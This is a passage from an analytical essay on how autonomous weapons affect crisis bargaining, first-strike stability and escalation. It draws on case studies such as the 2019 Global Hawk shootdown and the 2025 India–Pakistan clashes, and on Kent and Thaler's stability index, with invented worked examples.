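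In Wong and colleagues' wargame, the speed of autonomous systems led to escalation that the players had not intended. Altmann and Sauer had warned of this, but their examples of runaway software came from outside warfare. The wargame is closer to a military crisis because people made choices about forces, allies and threats while the machines reacted. But it was a single exploratory game, and its designers had to decide how the machines would behave. It makes unintended escalation more plausible, but does not show how often it would happen or whether crewed forces would have avoided it in the same position. Wong and colleagues recommend playing more scenarios.

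Players also chose how much autonomy to give their machines, and used that choice to show resolve and commitment during the conflict. A defender could do the same by switching its aircraft to attack without an operator's permission. This is an easy way to make backing down harder, but as with automated border defences, it works only if the challenger believes the machines are on that setting.

A weapon setting that shows resolve does so by removing a person's chance to stop an attack, which also makes the speed problem worse. If both sides respond to each other's signals by giving their weapons more autonomy, each will have less time to correct a mistake when the danger of one is greatest. Wong and colleagues expect machines to be worse than people at understanding signals during a crisis, particularly signals that the other side wants to de-escalate.

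Wong and colleagues conclude that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones, but also that people may not see the replacement of crewed systems as a weaker commitment to an ally. Both could be true if allies care more about whether a government stays than about who operates its equipment, while an attacker is still more hesitant to kill people than to destroy machines. The defender in the running example could then replace some soldiers in the province with machines without alarming the small state, but the challenger might be somewhat less deterred. Wong and colleagues leave the question open, warning that autonomous systems could affect America's ability to reassure its allies.

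### Iran in 2019

On 20 June 2019, Iran shot down a US Navy Global Hawk worth about $130 million. President Trump stressed that nobody was aboard and said a crew would have made "a big, big difference". Lin-Greenberg notes that the United States responded with a cyberattack rather than bombs. The World (2022) concludes that the incident did not start a wider war because the aircraft was a drone.

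That conclusion is too confident, because we cannot observe how the United States would have responded if the plane had carried a pilot. Trump said at the time that he had called off airstrikes on three sites shortly before they were due to happen, after hearing that about 150 people might die, which he thought out of proportion to the loss of a drone. The lack of a pilot therefore mattered, but it did not stop the United States from preparing an attack. The likely Iranian deaths also mattered, and they did not depend on whether the lost aircraft had a crew.

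Events six months later allow a rough comparison with the same president and opponent. In December 2019, a rocket attack in Iraq killed an American contractor. The United States blamed an Iranian-backed militia and bombed it. After a crowd attacked the American embassy in Baghdad, Trump ordered the killing of the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani. Far more violence followed the contractor's death than the loss of the $130 million drone, although the embassy attack and months of growing hostility also contributed.

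A drone killed Soleimani, and Iran responded by firing ballistic missiles at bases that housed American troops. A government that loses a drone may react more calmly because no crew was aboard, but that does not calm a government whose general the drone has killed. Lin-Greenberg's experiments deal with the loss of a drone. A defender that uses autonomous weapons to attack, and not just to patrol, should not expect the lack of a crew to calm its opponent.

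Two Turkish shootdowns of Russian aircraft, a month apart, provide a closer match. In October 2015, Turkey destroyed a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly denied losing any aircraft. In November, Turkey shot down a Russian jet, and a pilot died. According to Lin-Greenberg, Russia then bombed Turkish-backed rebels and a Turkish supply convoy in Syria, moved warships with long-range air defences to the Mediterranean and announced sanctions. A government can easily deny losing a drone because there is no prisoner or body to explain, which gives it a way to avoid retaliating that it lacks when it loses a crew.

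Losing a crew makes retaliation more likely, but the expected losses from a war can still prevent it. In 1969 North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance plane and killed all 31 people on board. The United States mobilised a large force but did not strike. Cases like this are harder to remember than those that fit the theory.

### India and Pakistan in 2025

India and Pakistan fought one recent crisis mainly with crewed jets and another with both jets and drones. In February 2019, after a militant attack on Indian troops, India sent jets to bomb what it said was a terrorist camp inside Pakistan. Pakistan shot down an Indian fighter and captured its pilot. Lin-Greenberg reports that pressure on Prime Minister Narendra Modi to retaliate grew and that India threatened missile strikes. Pakistan released the pilot before any strikes took place. The pilot's capture raised the danger, but it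 also let Pakistan make a quick concession that Indian voters would notice, which it could not have done by returning a wrecked drone.

The crisis of May 2025 began after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-controlled Kashmir. India struck targets in Pakistan on 7 May. Pakistan said it had shot down several Indian jets, and India later acknowledged losing some. Over the next few days, both countries used drones against each other on a larger scale than ever before. India said Pakistan had sent 300 to 400 drones towards 36 places in a single night, and Pakistan said it had shot down dozens of Indian drones. By 10 May each was attacking the other's air bases, and they agreed to a ceasefire that day.

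Fighting between India and Pakistan grew more intense after the drone exchanges began, but that doesn't show the drones caused this. India had already bombed Pakistan and lost crewed aircraft, and either government might have attacked air bases anyway. The ceasefire is equally weak evidence that drones kept the war small, because both countries have nuclear weapons and outside governments were pressing them to stop. The two governments also gave conflicting accounts of who had attacked what.

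According to MIT News, Lin-Greenberg describes drones as creating "new rungs on the escalation ladder". The drone exchanges between India and Pakistan in May 2025 look like one of these rungs, more serious than a diplomatic protest but less serious than bombing an air base. A government can stop at such a rung, as the United States did after Iran shot down its Global Hawk, but India and Pakistan were attacking each other's air bases within days.

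## What would defence planners have to measure?

Most of the numbers in the worked examples are invented. To apply the models to the disputed province, the defender's planners would need real numbers for both sides' forces. Some are already in budgets and audits. Others can only come from tests or simulations, and a few depend on what the challenger's leaders believe.

| Quantity in the models | What to measure | Existing source | Main difficulty |
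|---|---|---|---|
| Price of strength | Money spent per machine that reaches the province and works there | Contracts, transport budgets, CBO's life-cycle costs | Depends on defences the enemy has not yet shown |
| Time to mobilise | Days from the order until the force can fight | Exercise records | Units prepare for exercises they know about |
| Staff | People per system, including mechanics, guards and intelligence staff | GAO's audits of drone crews | Few figures for anyone but operators |
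| Losses and replacement | Machines lost per week, and machines that factories add | Counts from Ukraine, accident records | Another enemy would have other defences |
| Fighting cost (*c*) | Deaths, equipment and damage, set against the value of the province | Loss estimates, opinion surveys | No agreed price for a life or a province |
| Chance of winning when attacking first (p_f) and when attacked (p_s) | Share of simulated battles won in each order | Wargames and campaign models | Autonomous forces have almost no combat record |
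| The opponent's estimate of each | What its planners write, buy and rehearse | Intelligence, procurement requests | The opponent has reasons to mislead |

The contract price of a machine is only part of the cost of a unit of usable strength. Suppose a drone costs $50,000 to buy, $10,000 to store and test, and $20,000 to ship to the province in a crisis. If 80% still work after storage, 90% of those survive the journey and half of the survivors find and hit a target, then 36% of the drones succeed and the defender pays about $222,000 per hit. If new camouflage cut the hit rate from a half to a quarter, the cost per hit would double even if the defender's budget stayed the same. Only the shipping, about $56,000 of the $222,000, is a mobilisation cost.

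Variation in how long a force takes to get ready matters as much as the average. A force that usually needs two days but took six in one exercise out of ten will sometimes be late if the challenger gives four days' warning. Planners should also measure the time until the slowest necessary part is ready. If drones can fly within a day but their fuel trucks take four, the force needs four days.

Planners need to measure loss and replacement rates together. A force of 1,000 machines that loses 50 a day falls to half its size in ten days. If factories deliver 20 a day, this takes about 17 days.

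### Fighting the same battle twice

Two armies never fight the same war twice with the order of attack reversed, but a simulation can do this in four steps.

1. The analyst fixes both sides' forces, positions, stocks, software and readiness as they would stand on one day of the crisis.
2. The challenger attacks first. The analyst runs the battle many times with different weather, faults and luck, and the share of battles the challenger wins estimates p_f.
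3. The analyst restores the starting position and lets the defender attack first. The challenger's share of wins now estimates p_s.
4. The difference between the two is the first-strike advantage.

Each side should use its best plan for attacking and its best plan for being attacked, which may be quite different. With 1,000 independent runs of each order, chance leaves the difference in results uncertain by about four percentage points either way, and with 10,000 runs by about 1.4 points. Using the same weather and faults in both runs of each pair usually reduces this uncertainty further, but extra runs cannot correct a wrong assumption about the weapons.

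Defence planners most need to know how much of a force a surprise attack would destroy. As a crude model, suppose the two forces are equal, a surprise attack destroys a fraction *s* of the victim's machines, and each side's chance of winning is its share of the machines that remain. The first-strike advantage is then *s*/(2 − *s*). If the attack destroys a third of the victim's force, the attacker's chance of winning is 0.6 and the victim's is 0.4, so the advantage is 0.2, as in the earlier example of a somewhat exposed crewed force.

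Glenn Kent, a US Air Force general who later became a RAND analyst, calculated how many nuclear missiles scattered over an area would survive an attack. He describes the method in his memoir, *Thinking About America's Defense* (RAND, 2008). If each attacking missile destroys everything within 3.5 square kilometres and the targets could be anywhere within 3,000 square kilometres, 1,000 attacking missiles leave 31% of the targets intact. A side that wants 300 missiles to survive therefore has to start with 963.

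If each warhead is conventional and destroys 0.01 square kilometres, the same arithmetic leaves 99.7% of the hidden machines intact after 1,000 blind shots. An attacker using conventional warheads therefore has to find the drones before it can destroy many of them. Planners would have to measure the share of storage sites the challenger could locate, which the defender can roughly estimate by having its own intelligence analysts look for them.

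The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative American think tank, recently had GPT-5.1, an OpenAI language model, repeatedly simulate a conflict between the United States and China. The exercise varied who used nuclear weapons first and randomly changed assumptions such as alliance cohesion and appetite for risk. Varying the assumptions is worth copying, but the cases compared, American first use and a Chinese strike on Guam, differ in more than who moves first. A language model's account of a war is also a much weaker guide to who would win than a simulation that tracks each side's losses.

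### Kent and Thaler's stability index

*A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988) defined first-strike stability as a situation in which neither superpower thinks the other has a reason to attack first during a crisis. In RAND's *First-Strike Stability* (1989), Kent and Thaler developed an index that reduced the comparison between attacking and being attacked to a single number for American and Soviet nuclear forces. Kent's memoir gives the calculation.

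1. The side that strikes first attacks the other's weapons in order of return. It starts with submarines in port and bombers on the ground, then turns to missiles in silos. The analyst counts the weapons each side has left.
2. A curve converts those weapons into damage to the things each country values, such as its population and industry. The curve flattens because later weapons hit less valuable targets. On Kent's curves, 2,000 weapons would destroy 80% of American value but only about 55% of Soviet value, which was less concentrated.
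3. Each side's cost is the share of its own value that it loses, plus 0.3 times the share of the enemy's value that survives.
4. For each side, the analyst divides the cost of going first by the cost of going second. The index is the product of the two ratios.

The index ranges from 0 to 1. It is 1 if neither side can reduce its own damage by striking first, and 0 if either side could avoid all damage by doing so.

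In an invented example, the side that strikes first loses 40% of its value and destroys 80% of the enemy's. Each side's cost is the share of its own value it loses plus 0.3 times the share of the enemy's value that survives. Going first therefore costs 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.46, and going second costs 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.98. The ratio of the first cost to the second is 0.47 for each side, and the index, which is the product of the two ratios, is 0.22. If both sides hide more of their weapons, so that the first striker loses 65% and the victim 75%, the costs are 0.725 and 0.855 and the index rises to 0.72.

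The index compares the cost of striking first with the cost of being struck first, though it is often described as using the cost of waiting. Kent defined the expected cost of waiting as the cost of being struck first multiplied by the probability of an enemy attack. The index leaves that probability out, so it measures how much advantage the forces would give to a first strike if war seemed certain. Kent used it to compare forces and did not treat its absolute level as meaningful. He used "crisis stability" for a broader concept that included stress, wrong information and misread intentions, and he thought nobody could quantify it. Paul Davis, also at RAND, tried to model the decision-makers too in *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking* (1989).

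Some results were awkward for supporters of arms control. Kent and colleagues found that stability depended more on the types of weapon and how a state based them than on their number, so reductions could make a first strike more tempting. Putting forces on alert early in a crisis could improve stability, since alerted forces are harder to destroy. Even cheating on a treaty could improve it, if each side knew that the other had extra weapons but not where they were. Canavan's *Costs of Strikes Between Vulnerable Missile Forces* found that stability increases as the number of weapons on each missile falls. A warehouse holding 500 drones presents the same problem as a missile with many warheads, because one hit destroys them all.

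### What changes for conventional machines

Conventional forces raise some of the same questions. According to DefenceTalk's *Long Range Strike*, a RAND study compared fighters, bombers and missiles to see which best supported crisis stability, since forces in a crisis have to deter without suggesting that an attack is imminent. But Kent's index needs three changes before a planner can use it for the province.

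Cost has to include the chance of losing the province. A simple version adds that chance to the cost of fighting, c_A, so the challenger's total cost is 1 − p_f + c_A if it goes first and 1 − p_s + c_A if it goes second. The table uses this version for two equal sides.

| Forces | p_f | p_s | Fighting cost to each side | Adapted index | Does a safe settlement exist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crewed, somewhat exposed | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.54 | Yes |
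| Cheap, as exposed as the crewed force | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.50 | No |
| Very cheap, less exposed | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.65 | No |
| Cheap, dispersed | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.08 | 0.76 | Yes |

The very cheap force scores better on the index than the crewed one, yet it leaves no settlement that removes both sides' reason to strike. The index does not show this because it compares two ways of fighting with each other, not with peace. Kent could leave peace out because every nuclear exchange in his model is worse than no exchange. But a surprise attack on a province may leave the attacker better off than peace would, so a planner should always check Fearon's condition, that the first-strike advantage must not exceed the total cost of war, alongside the index.

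The simulation should also run for weeks and include production. Kent's calculation covers a single exchange, but a conventional war can last long enough for factories to replace the machines lost on the first day, so a successful first strike may be worth less than it looks.

Third, putting drones on alert changes both p_f and p_s, so the analyst has to recalculate them for the alerted force. Taking drones out of a warehouse makes them harder to hit, as Kent argued for bombers and submarines, but it can also put them within range of the enemy's airfields. The analyst also has to assess defences against both full and weakened attacks, because a system that would fail against a full attack may cope with the few machines that survive a first strike. Kent and Thaler (1990), in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, concluded that limited missile defences could stop accidental launches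 without undermining stability, but that the planned American build-up seemed to go beyond that level.

A high score may also weaken the defender's promise to protect an ally. Kent pointed out that extended deterrence relied on Soviet fear that invading an ally would lead to uncontrollable escalation, and that first-strike stability reduces the pressure that creates that fear.

### When the ranges are too wide

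In practice, planners would measure these quantities as ranges. Suppose the planner's best evidence puts the two sides' total fighting cost between 0.16 and 0.30 of the province's value and the first-strike advantage between 0.10 and 0.25. Under the crude rule above, that range for the advantage means a surprise attack would destroy between 18% and 40% of the victim's force. No safe settlement exists if the advantage is 0.25 and the cost is 0.16, but one exists for any cost in the planner's range if the advantage is 0.10. The planner therefore cannot tell from this evidence whether the crisis is stable.

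| What the planner learns | First-strike advantage | Total fighting cost | Does a safe settlement exist? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 0.10 to 0.25 | 0.16 to 0.30 | Unknown |
| The advantage is at most 0.16 | 0.10 to 0.16 | 0.16 to 0.30 | Yes |
| War would cost at least 0.25 | 0.10 to 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.30 | Yes |
| Both limits are 0.20 | 0.10 to 0.20 | 0.20 to 0.30 | Yes |
| The advantage is exactly 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.16 to 0.30 | Unknown |
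| The advantage is high and the cost low | 0.21 to 0.25 | 0.16 to 0.20 | No |

A planner who narrows only one range has to cut the range for the advantage by 60% or the range for the cost by 64% to show that the crisis is stable. Narrowing both by about a third is enough. In practice, the planner could show that a surprise attack would destroy no more than about 27% of either force, perhaps by testing how many sites each side can find.

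Better data on only one quantity cannot show that this crisis is unstable. Even a perfect measurement of the advantage would not determine whether the crisis is stable if the value fell between 0.16 and 0.25. A planner who treated every value in both ranges as equally likely would put the chance of a safe settlement at 81%, but ranges this wide usually reflect ignorance, and there is no reason to assume that the values in them are equally likely.

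Planners would also need to know each side's share of the total cost, because a settlement has to suit each side separately. With odds of 0.6 and 0.4 and a total cost of 0.30, Fearon's condition holds. But if the challenger's cost is only 0.05 and the defender's is 0.25, the challenger needs at least 0.55 of the province to stay at peace, so it would attack if offered an even split.

The challenger will act on its own estimates, so the planner should repeat the calculation using only what the challenger is likely to know. Slantchev warns that both overconfidence and pessimism can cause war. An overconfident state may mobilise too little to make a determined opponent back down, while a pessimistic one may decide that coercion would take too much effort and go to war instead. Where the two calculations differ, the defender can consider whether telling the challenger the truth would do more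 good than harm.

### Predicting how accurate the weapons will be

Much of the uncertainty about p_f and p_s comes from the software that finds the targets. According to Kuntz (2025), in the CSIS report *Artificial Intelligence and War*, the Pentagon lacked the tools to predict that software's accuracy in June 2025. Some programmes had excellent measures of their own, but Kuntz found no sign of measures that could inform decisions across the department. The Pentagon's general guidance was that AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable, terms that give an analyst no number to put into a simulation. Tarraf (2019), in the RAND study *The Department of Defense Posture for Artificial Intelligence*, had already found that the Pentagon had a vision for AI but lacked the baselines and metrics to go with it.

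Kuntz distinguishes accuracy from robustness. A soldier needs accuracy, meaning that the software will pick out enemy tanks and nothing else in today's battle. A government deciding whether to send a force needs robustness, meaning that software which worked in the past will work in a future battle that nobody can yet fully describe. Predicting who would win a war depends on robustness.

An autonomous weapon could pass every peacetime test and still fail in war. In one of Kuntz's examples, analysts train software to find Russian units using photographs of winter exercises, when the trees are bare. The invasion comes in spring, when leaves and good camouflage hide the units. The opponent can also mislead on purpose. A missile might swerve right in every test for years, then swerve left on the first day of the war, when the defender's interceptors are prepared for a right swerve.

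Machines that share software also fail together, and an average accuracy figure does not show this. Suppose 1,000 drones each have a 70% chance of hitting a target. If their failures are independent, between about 670 and 730 will hit. Now suppose there is a 90% chance that the software can handle the enemy's new camouflage, in which case 75% of the drones hit, and a 10% chance that it can't, in which case 25% hit. The average is still 70%, but the defender gets either roughly 750 hits or roughly 250. A planner who entered 70% into the simulation would miss the 10% chance of getting only 250 hits and probably losing the war.

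Kuntz suggests borrowing methods from businesses, which measure how far new data have moved away from the training data and replace the oldest data on a schedule. Software trained on several kinds of evidence, such as shape, heat and metal content, should be harder to fool, although it would still struggle where both armies use Russian tanks. Kuntz also wants senior commanders to spend two to four years testing new ways of fighting in wargames that are recorded in detail.

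These tools would probably narrow estimates of accuracy against known equipment more than estimates of a war's outcome. CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making* (2025) warns that combat data are scarce and that sensors and deception can bias what commanders know about both sides. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) attributes the success of commercial AI partly to institutional conditions that may not exist in war. The war in Ukraine has produced a lot of data on drones, but the data describe particular armies, defences and landscapes. A planner could use them to check a simulation of that war before trusting the same simulation for a war over an island.

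### Scoring escalation from past crises

Simulated battles do not show how governments will react before the fighting starts. Douglass, Gartzke and colleagues (2024), in *What Is Escalation?*, studied this using written accounts of 475 international crises since 1918. They broke each account into steps and recorded who did what to whom, using expert readers and a language model. The model raised the number of recorded events from 9,358 to 15,487. They then trained a statistical program to predict, from 140 kinds of behaviour and detail, how many steps of the crisis remained. An action counted as escalatory if the program predicted a longer crisis after it.

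Mobilising forces, testing weapons and moving tens of thousands of troops usually meant that a crisis was still in its early stages. New military alliances were the strongest sign of a longer crisis. Intensive fighting, retreats and large gains of territory suggested that the end was near. Douglass and colleagues think this fits bargaining models of war, since battles show both sides who is likely to win.

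This measure is flawed for the defender because a challenger's seizure of the whole province would score as calming if it took three days and everyone accepted it. The steps are also sentences in a narrative, so a crisis looks longer if its historian wrote more about it. Douglass and colleagues stress that their results are correlations. Governments may mobilise because they already expect a long crisis, in which case mobilising less would not shorten it.

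Planners could still use the data to find past crises that began in a similar way and see how they ended. They can learn little from it so far about replacing crews with machines, because the list of armed acts, which runs from raising an alert to annexing territory, has no separate entry for uncrewed forces. To learn whether crises are shorter when a side loses only machines, someone would have to go back through the accounts and record which aircraft had crews.

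## Which assumptions of the models fail?

Five simplifying assumptions in the bargaining and mobilisation models fit autonomous weapons poorly. Better data would not help a planner whose model makes the wrong assumptions about a war. Each of the five can be defended, but some of the models' conclusions change.

### The enemy helps to set the cost of fighting

Fearon gives each side a single cost of war, whatever the enemy attacks. In the earlier examples, when machines cut a side's cost from 0.15 to 0.05, the enemy kept attacking the same targets even though losing them no longer hurt that side. Gartzke expects the enemy to look for other targets.

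He starts from the premise that fighting ends disputes by revealing which side is stronger and which will endure more. He separates the two with an episode of *Star Trek* in which two planets fight by computer simulation, and citizens listed as dead report to disintegration booths. The deaths show how much each planet will bear, but the simulation cannot show whose real army would win. A war between robot armies, by contrast, shows whose machines are better but little about what either government would give up, because both bought machines to avoid such losses.

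If only one side has autonomous weapons, its opponent can destroy them, but factories will replace them. The opponent can also infer that a state that sends machines is sensitive to deaths and may not care much about the dispute. It might then expect a modest number of deaths to make that state leave, as 18 American deaths in Mogadishu led the United States to leave Somalia. With no soldiers within reach, the opponent has to give in or attack leaders, supply lines, allies or civilians.

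The same thing can happen when both sides have machines. A government whose robots lose can refuse to accept defeat, as Saddam Hussein did when he stayed in Kuwait through the air campaign of 1991. The winner then has to offer generous terms or hurt the loser more. Britain and the United States entered the Second World War relying on bombers to avoid another slaughter in the trenches. Bomber crews could rarely hit precise targets, and the campaign turned into the mass killing of civilians. Gartzke concludes that a war that harms no people can settle only minor disputes, so in larger ones somebody will start harming people. He expects force to become more frequent and less decisive, though some weaker states will concede because they cannot win.

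American drone strikes in Pakistan provide a partial test. Gartzke and Walsh (2022), in *The drawbacks of drones*, found that strikes that killed militants increased terrorist attacks on civilians in cities and did not reduce attacks on government targets. Civilian deaths from the strikes had no discernible effect on terrorism. They think the strikes pushed militants into cities, where the ground was unfamiliar and the government stronger, so the militants turned to civilian targets. *Drones, Surveillance, and Violence*, by contrast, links one drone programme to 9 to 13 fewer insurgent attacks a month in the area it covered, where there had been about 21 a month the year before. Both findings can be true if some of the violence moved. Neither study involves an opponent like the challenger, which could reach the defender's cities more easily than the militants could but would have more to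 lose from retaliation.

In the earlier case where both sides automate, the benefit depends on whether governments foresee a war spreading. Automating cut the expected loss per crisis from 4.7% of the province's value to 1.6%. Now suppose any war would spread to both sides' cities and add 0.10 to each side's cost of war. If neither government foresees this, they still fight a quarter of the time, and the expected loss rises to 6.6%, above the 4.7% with crews. If both foresee it, the challenger demands 0.60 of the province, every defender accepts, and there is no war. War is avoided even if both expect only one war in four to spread.

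A defender of the models can therefore reply that *c* was always the cost that governments expect, including the cost of the enemy's response. Lake and Wan (2025) describe bargaining theorists as starting from an ideal in which negotiation is efficient and war does not occur, then asking what prevents it. In those terms, the obstacle Gartzke identifies is that one government may expect a low-cost war while its opponent plans to raise the cost. This reply saves the theory, but it means that a planner can no longer work out *c* from the price of the machines.

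### Some people decide and others pay

Fearon also treats each state as a single actor that bears its own costs. He wrote in a footnote that leaders who gain from war while the population suffers are very important in practice, but he left them out.

Jackson and Morelli's *Political Bias and War* allows leaders' interests to differ from their country's. It defines a leader's political bias as the leader's share of the gains from war divided by the leader's share of what is at risk. An unbiased leader has a bias of 1, while a general who would take most of the credit for a victory has a higher bias.

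In a simple example, two equally rich countries each have an even chance of winning a war. The winner takes half of the loser's wealth, and the war costs each country 15% of its own.

1. An unbiased leader expects to gain 25% of the country's wealth and lose 40%, so war is not worthwhile.
2. A leader with a bias of 2 counts the gain as 50%, and wants war.
3. The same leader counts a payment double too, so a payment of 5% is enough to keep the peace. The other country, if its leader is unbiased, expects to lose 15% in a war and would gladly pay.
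4. If machines cut the cost of war to 5%, the biased leader wants at least 10%, and the other country will pay no more than 5%. They fight.

Neither side in this example is hiding information, and the prize is divisible, so lower war costs could not close the bargaining range in Fearon's basic model, but they can when a leader is biased. The table applies Jackson and Morelli's formulas to the same two countries, assuming that one leader is unbiased and that a country that accepts payment keeps the peace.

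| Cost of war to each country | Bias above which a leader wants war | Bias above which no payment prevents it |
|---|---|---|
| 15% of its wealth | 1.6 | 4 |
| 5% of its wealth | 1.2 | 1.5 |

Machines may also increase the bias itself. If a leader mainly fears losing office over dead soldiers, replacing crews reduces the leader's risk more than the country's, since the population still pays taxes and lives near the targets. Gartzke expects machines to free governments from having to build political support before using force. For example, according to *The Efficacy of U.S. Drone Strikes in Pakistan*, the president did not have to ask Congress to approve the strikes because they involved no ground troops and no serious threat of American casualties.

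Sometimes the losses from launching a drone fall on another country. In February 2018 an Iranian drone flew from Syria into Israel, which shot it down and bombed the airbase it had come from. Syrian missiles then brought down an Israeli F-16, and Israel struck Syrian air defences and positions near Damascus until Russia intervened. According to a paper in The Forge, an Australian defence publication, Iran would have been very unlikely to risk a crewed aircraft against Israel's defences. Nobody can check that claim, but Syrian forces suffered much of the damage that followed Iran's decision to send the drone.

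Software that advises leaders could widen the gap further. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”?*, expect AI to play a growing part in decisions about going to war. They worry that leaders will treat its recommendations as reasoned judgements and feel less responsible for the result. They add that American technology companies, which increasingly supply the armed forces, profit from describing competition with China as a race for survival. McCauley (2026), in *Promise or peril?*, argues that AI decision support could change how people weigh violence and when they resort to war. These arguments are speculative, since nobody has measured the effect on a decision to start a war.

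Political bias can also discourage war. Jackson and Morelli note that an elected leader who would lose office after a defeat may weigh the costs of war too heavily. Replacing crews with autonomous weapons might bring that leader's interests closer to the country's. Jackson and Morelli also find that voters may gain from choosing a somewhat biased leader, who can get better terms from other states. *Domestic Constraints in Crisis Bargaining* (2021) studies political bias, the penalty for backing down and hidden information together. The models can therefore include the gap between leaders' and citizens' interests, although researchers would have to estimate its size for a particular government.

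### Nobody can count software

In Slantchev's model, each side sees the other's force before making its next move, and the defender's force deters because the challenger can see how strong it is. This assumption fits autonomous weapons less well than crewed divisions. A challenger can judge a crewed division fairly well by counting its tanks, watching its exercises and recalling how similar divisions have fought. But two drones with identical hardware may perform very differently in battle if one runs older software, and an update can change a whole force overnight without moving any machines.

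As an invented example, suppose the challenger has 300 drones, the defender sends 600, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of total strength. If the defender's software can cope with local jamming, each defending drone is worth two of the challenger's. If it can't, each is worth half of one. War would cost the challenger 0.30 of the province's value, and the defender is sure to fight.

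A challenger that knew the software worked would estimate its chance of winning at 20% and not attack, but one that thought the software equally likely to work or fail would estimate 35% and attack. The defender could demonstrate the software to prove that it works. But if the demonstration helped the challenger find a partial countermeasure, so that each of the defender's drones was worth only one of the challenger's, the challenger's chance of winning would be 33% and it would still attack.

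The defender needs 350 drones to deter a challenger that knows the software works, and about 775 to deter one that doesn't know. Even at half the price, the 775 drones would cost more than 350 at full price. The earlier result that a defender with cheap enough forces can deter every challenger therefore depends on the challenger seeing how strong those forces are.

Green and Long's *Conceal or Reveal?* describes this trade-off for secret weapons in general. If a state reveals them, opponents may counter them, but if it hides them, opponents underestimate it. Green and Long find that states are more willing to reveal a capability that they could duplicate or that the opponent may be unable to counter. According to Jensen's *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, a state might reveal a secret capability during a crisis as a substitute for direct military action, to reduce the risk in a game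 of brinkmanship, or to make up for weakness on the battlefield.

Software meets some of these conditions. A defender with several targeting programs could demonstrate one and keep the others secret. A defender that expects its software to be out of date within months also gives up little by showing it. But the demonstration goes out of date just as quickly, so a challenger that saw it cannot know what software the drones are running a few months later.

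The strength of crewed armies was also hard to judge. Before the war of 1904, Russia's leaders felt almost certain of beating Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought the chances were even. Fey and Ramsay's models already cover states that hide their strength. But autonomous weapons make counting the forces at the border less useful for reducing this uncertainty.

Fearon also thinks rational leaders should distrust their own estimates, because they know the other side is hiding information. AI forecasts could weaken that caution. Erskine and Miller warn of automation bias, the tendency to accept what a computer produces, and expect it to affect decisions about starting wars as well as fighting them. If each government's software overrated its own side and neither leader questioned the estimate, they might not find a deal that both would accept.

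### A war that neither government chose

In most of these models, war begins because the defender chooses to reject a demand or one side chooses to attack. Schelling's game allows for an unprovoked attack with probability *P*, but *P* does not depend on how many weapons are at the border or how long they stay there.

Erskine and Miller argue that automated self-defence could in effect let a machine start a war. This could happen, for example, if clashes between autonomous craft escalate out of control, which Altmann and Sauer also feared, or if a program responds to a cyberattack with force. International talks have concentrated on how AI behaves in battle and have rarely considered how it might start one. Nuclear weapons are the exception, since several governments, including those of the United States and China, have said that people must control any decision to use them.

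The best-known disaster involving an automated defence system happened on 3 July 1988, when the American cruiser USS Vincennes, in the Persian Gulf during the Iran-Iraq War, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship carried Aegis, which tracks aircraft and guides missiles. The paper in The Forge blames Aegis for identifying the airliner as an attacking fighter, and notes that the crew fired despite conflicting data. The US Navy's investigation put more of the blame on the crew, some of whom reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, although the system's recordings showed it climbing.

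The United States called the shootdown an accident. Ayatollah Khomeini called it a "barbaric massacre" and urged Iranians to fight America. But the two countries did not go to war, and within three weeks Iran accepted a ceasefire with Iraq. Governments can mistake an accident for an attack and still decide against war. An autonomous ship would have had no crew to misread the recordings, but no one aboard could have held fire in response to the conflicting data.

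Accidents change the earlier conclusions that stored machines give diplomacy more time and that halving the price of force for both sides leaves the chance of war the same. In the invented figures below, the two sides' machines have a 1% chance each day of starting a clash, and one clash in five grows into a war before the governments can stop it. If both sides double their forces, four times as many pairs of machines could meet, so the table multiplies the daily risk by four.

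| Forces near the border | Chance of an accidental war in 10 days | Chance in 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| Original size | 2% | 11% |
| Doubled on both sides | 8% | 38% |

Real machines would not all meet each other, so the risk would probably grow more slowly than this. It would still grow with the size of the forces, whereas in Slantchev's formula only their ratio matters. A government that can wait two months should therefore pull its machines back from the other side's while it waits.

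A clash is not yet a war. The governments face the same choice as before, and war is still costly for both, but the clash may have changed each side's chance of winning. Suppose the forces were equal, war would cost each side 0.08 of the province's value, and the clash destroys a third of the defender's machines. The challenger's chance of winning rises from 50% to 60%, so the minimum share of the province it will accept rises from 0.42 to 0.52. An even split would have kept the peace before the clash but no longer does. The two sides have to find a new deal while their remaining machines are still facing each other.

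Some governments may accept this danger deliberately because automation can make a threat more believable, as Schwartz and Horowitz's experiments suggested. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a study of AI models in simulated nuclear crises, describes that finding as troubling for crisis stability. Requiring a person to approve each attack would help only if that person actually checked it. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* warns that systems designed to reduce mental load also encourage people to hand over too much of their judgement.

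### A war that depends on factories

Fearon treats war as a costly lottery in which each side bears its costs once and a single draw decides the outcome. When factories can replace machines every month, the outcome may depend on how fast the two sides fight.

Suppose the challenger starts with 10,000 drones and builds 1,000 a month, while the defender starts with 4,000 and builds 2,000 a month. Each side loses the same number in battle.

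| Drones each side loses per month | Challenger runs out after | Defender runs out after |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 3.3 months | 2 months |
| 3,000 | 5 months | 4 months |
| 2,200 | 8.3 months | 20 months |
| 2,000 | 10 months | Never |

The challenger wins if the war is fast enough to cause more than about 2,670 losses a month; otherwise the defender wins. No single probability of winning describes this contest, because the outcome depends on which side controls the pace. The challenger has a reason to attack with its full force at the start, even if surprise gives it no advantage, and the defender has a reason to hide its drones and avoid large battles. Gartzke sees the same pattern in wars between strong and weak opponents, where the strong seek a decisive battle and the weak try to outlast them.

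The cost of a war also depends on its pace. RAND's researchers expect replaceable forces to prolong wars, and a long enough war cancels the saving from replacing crews with machines.

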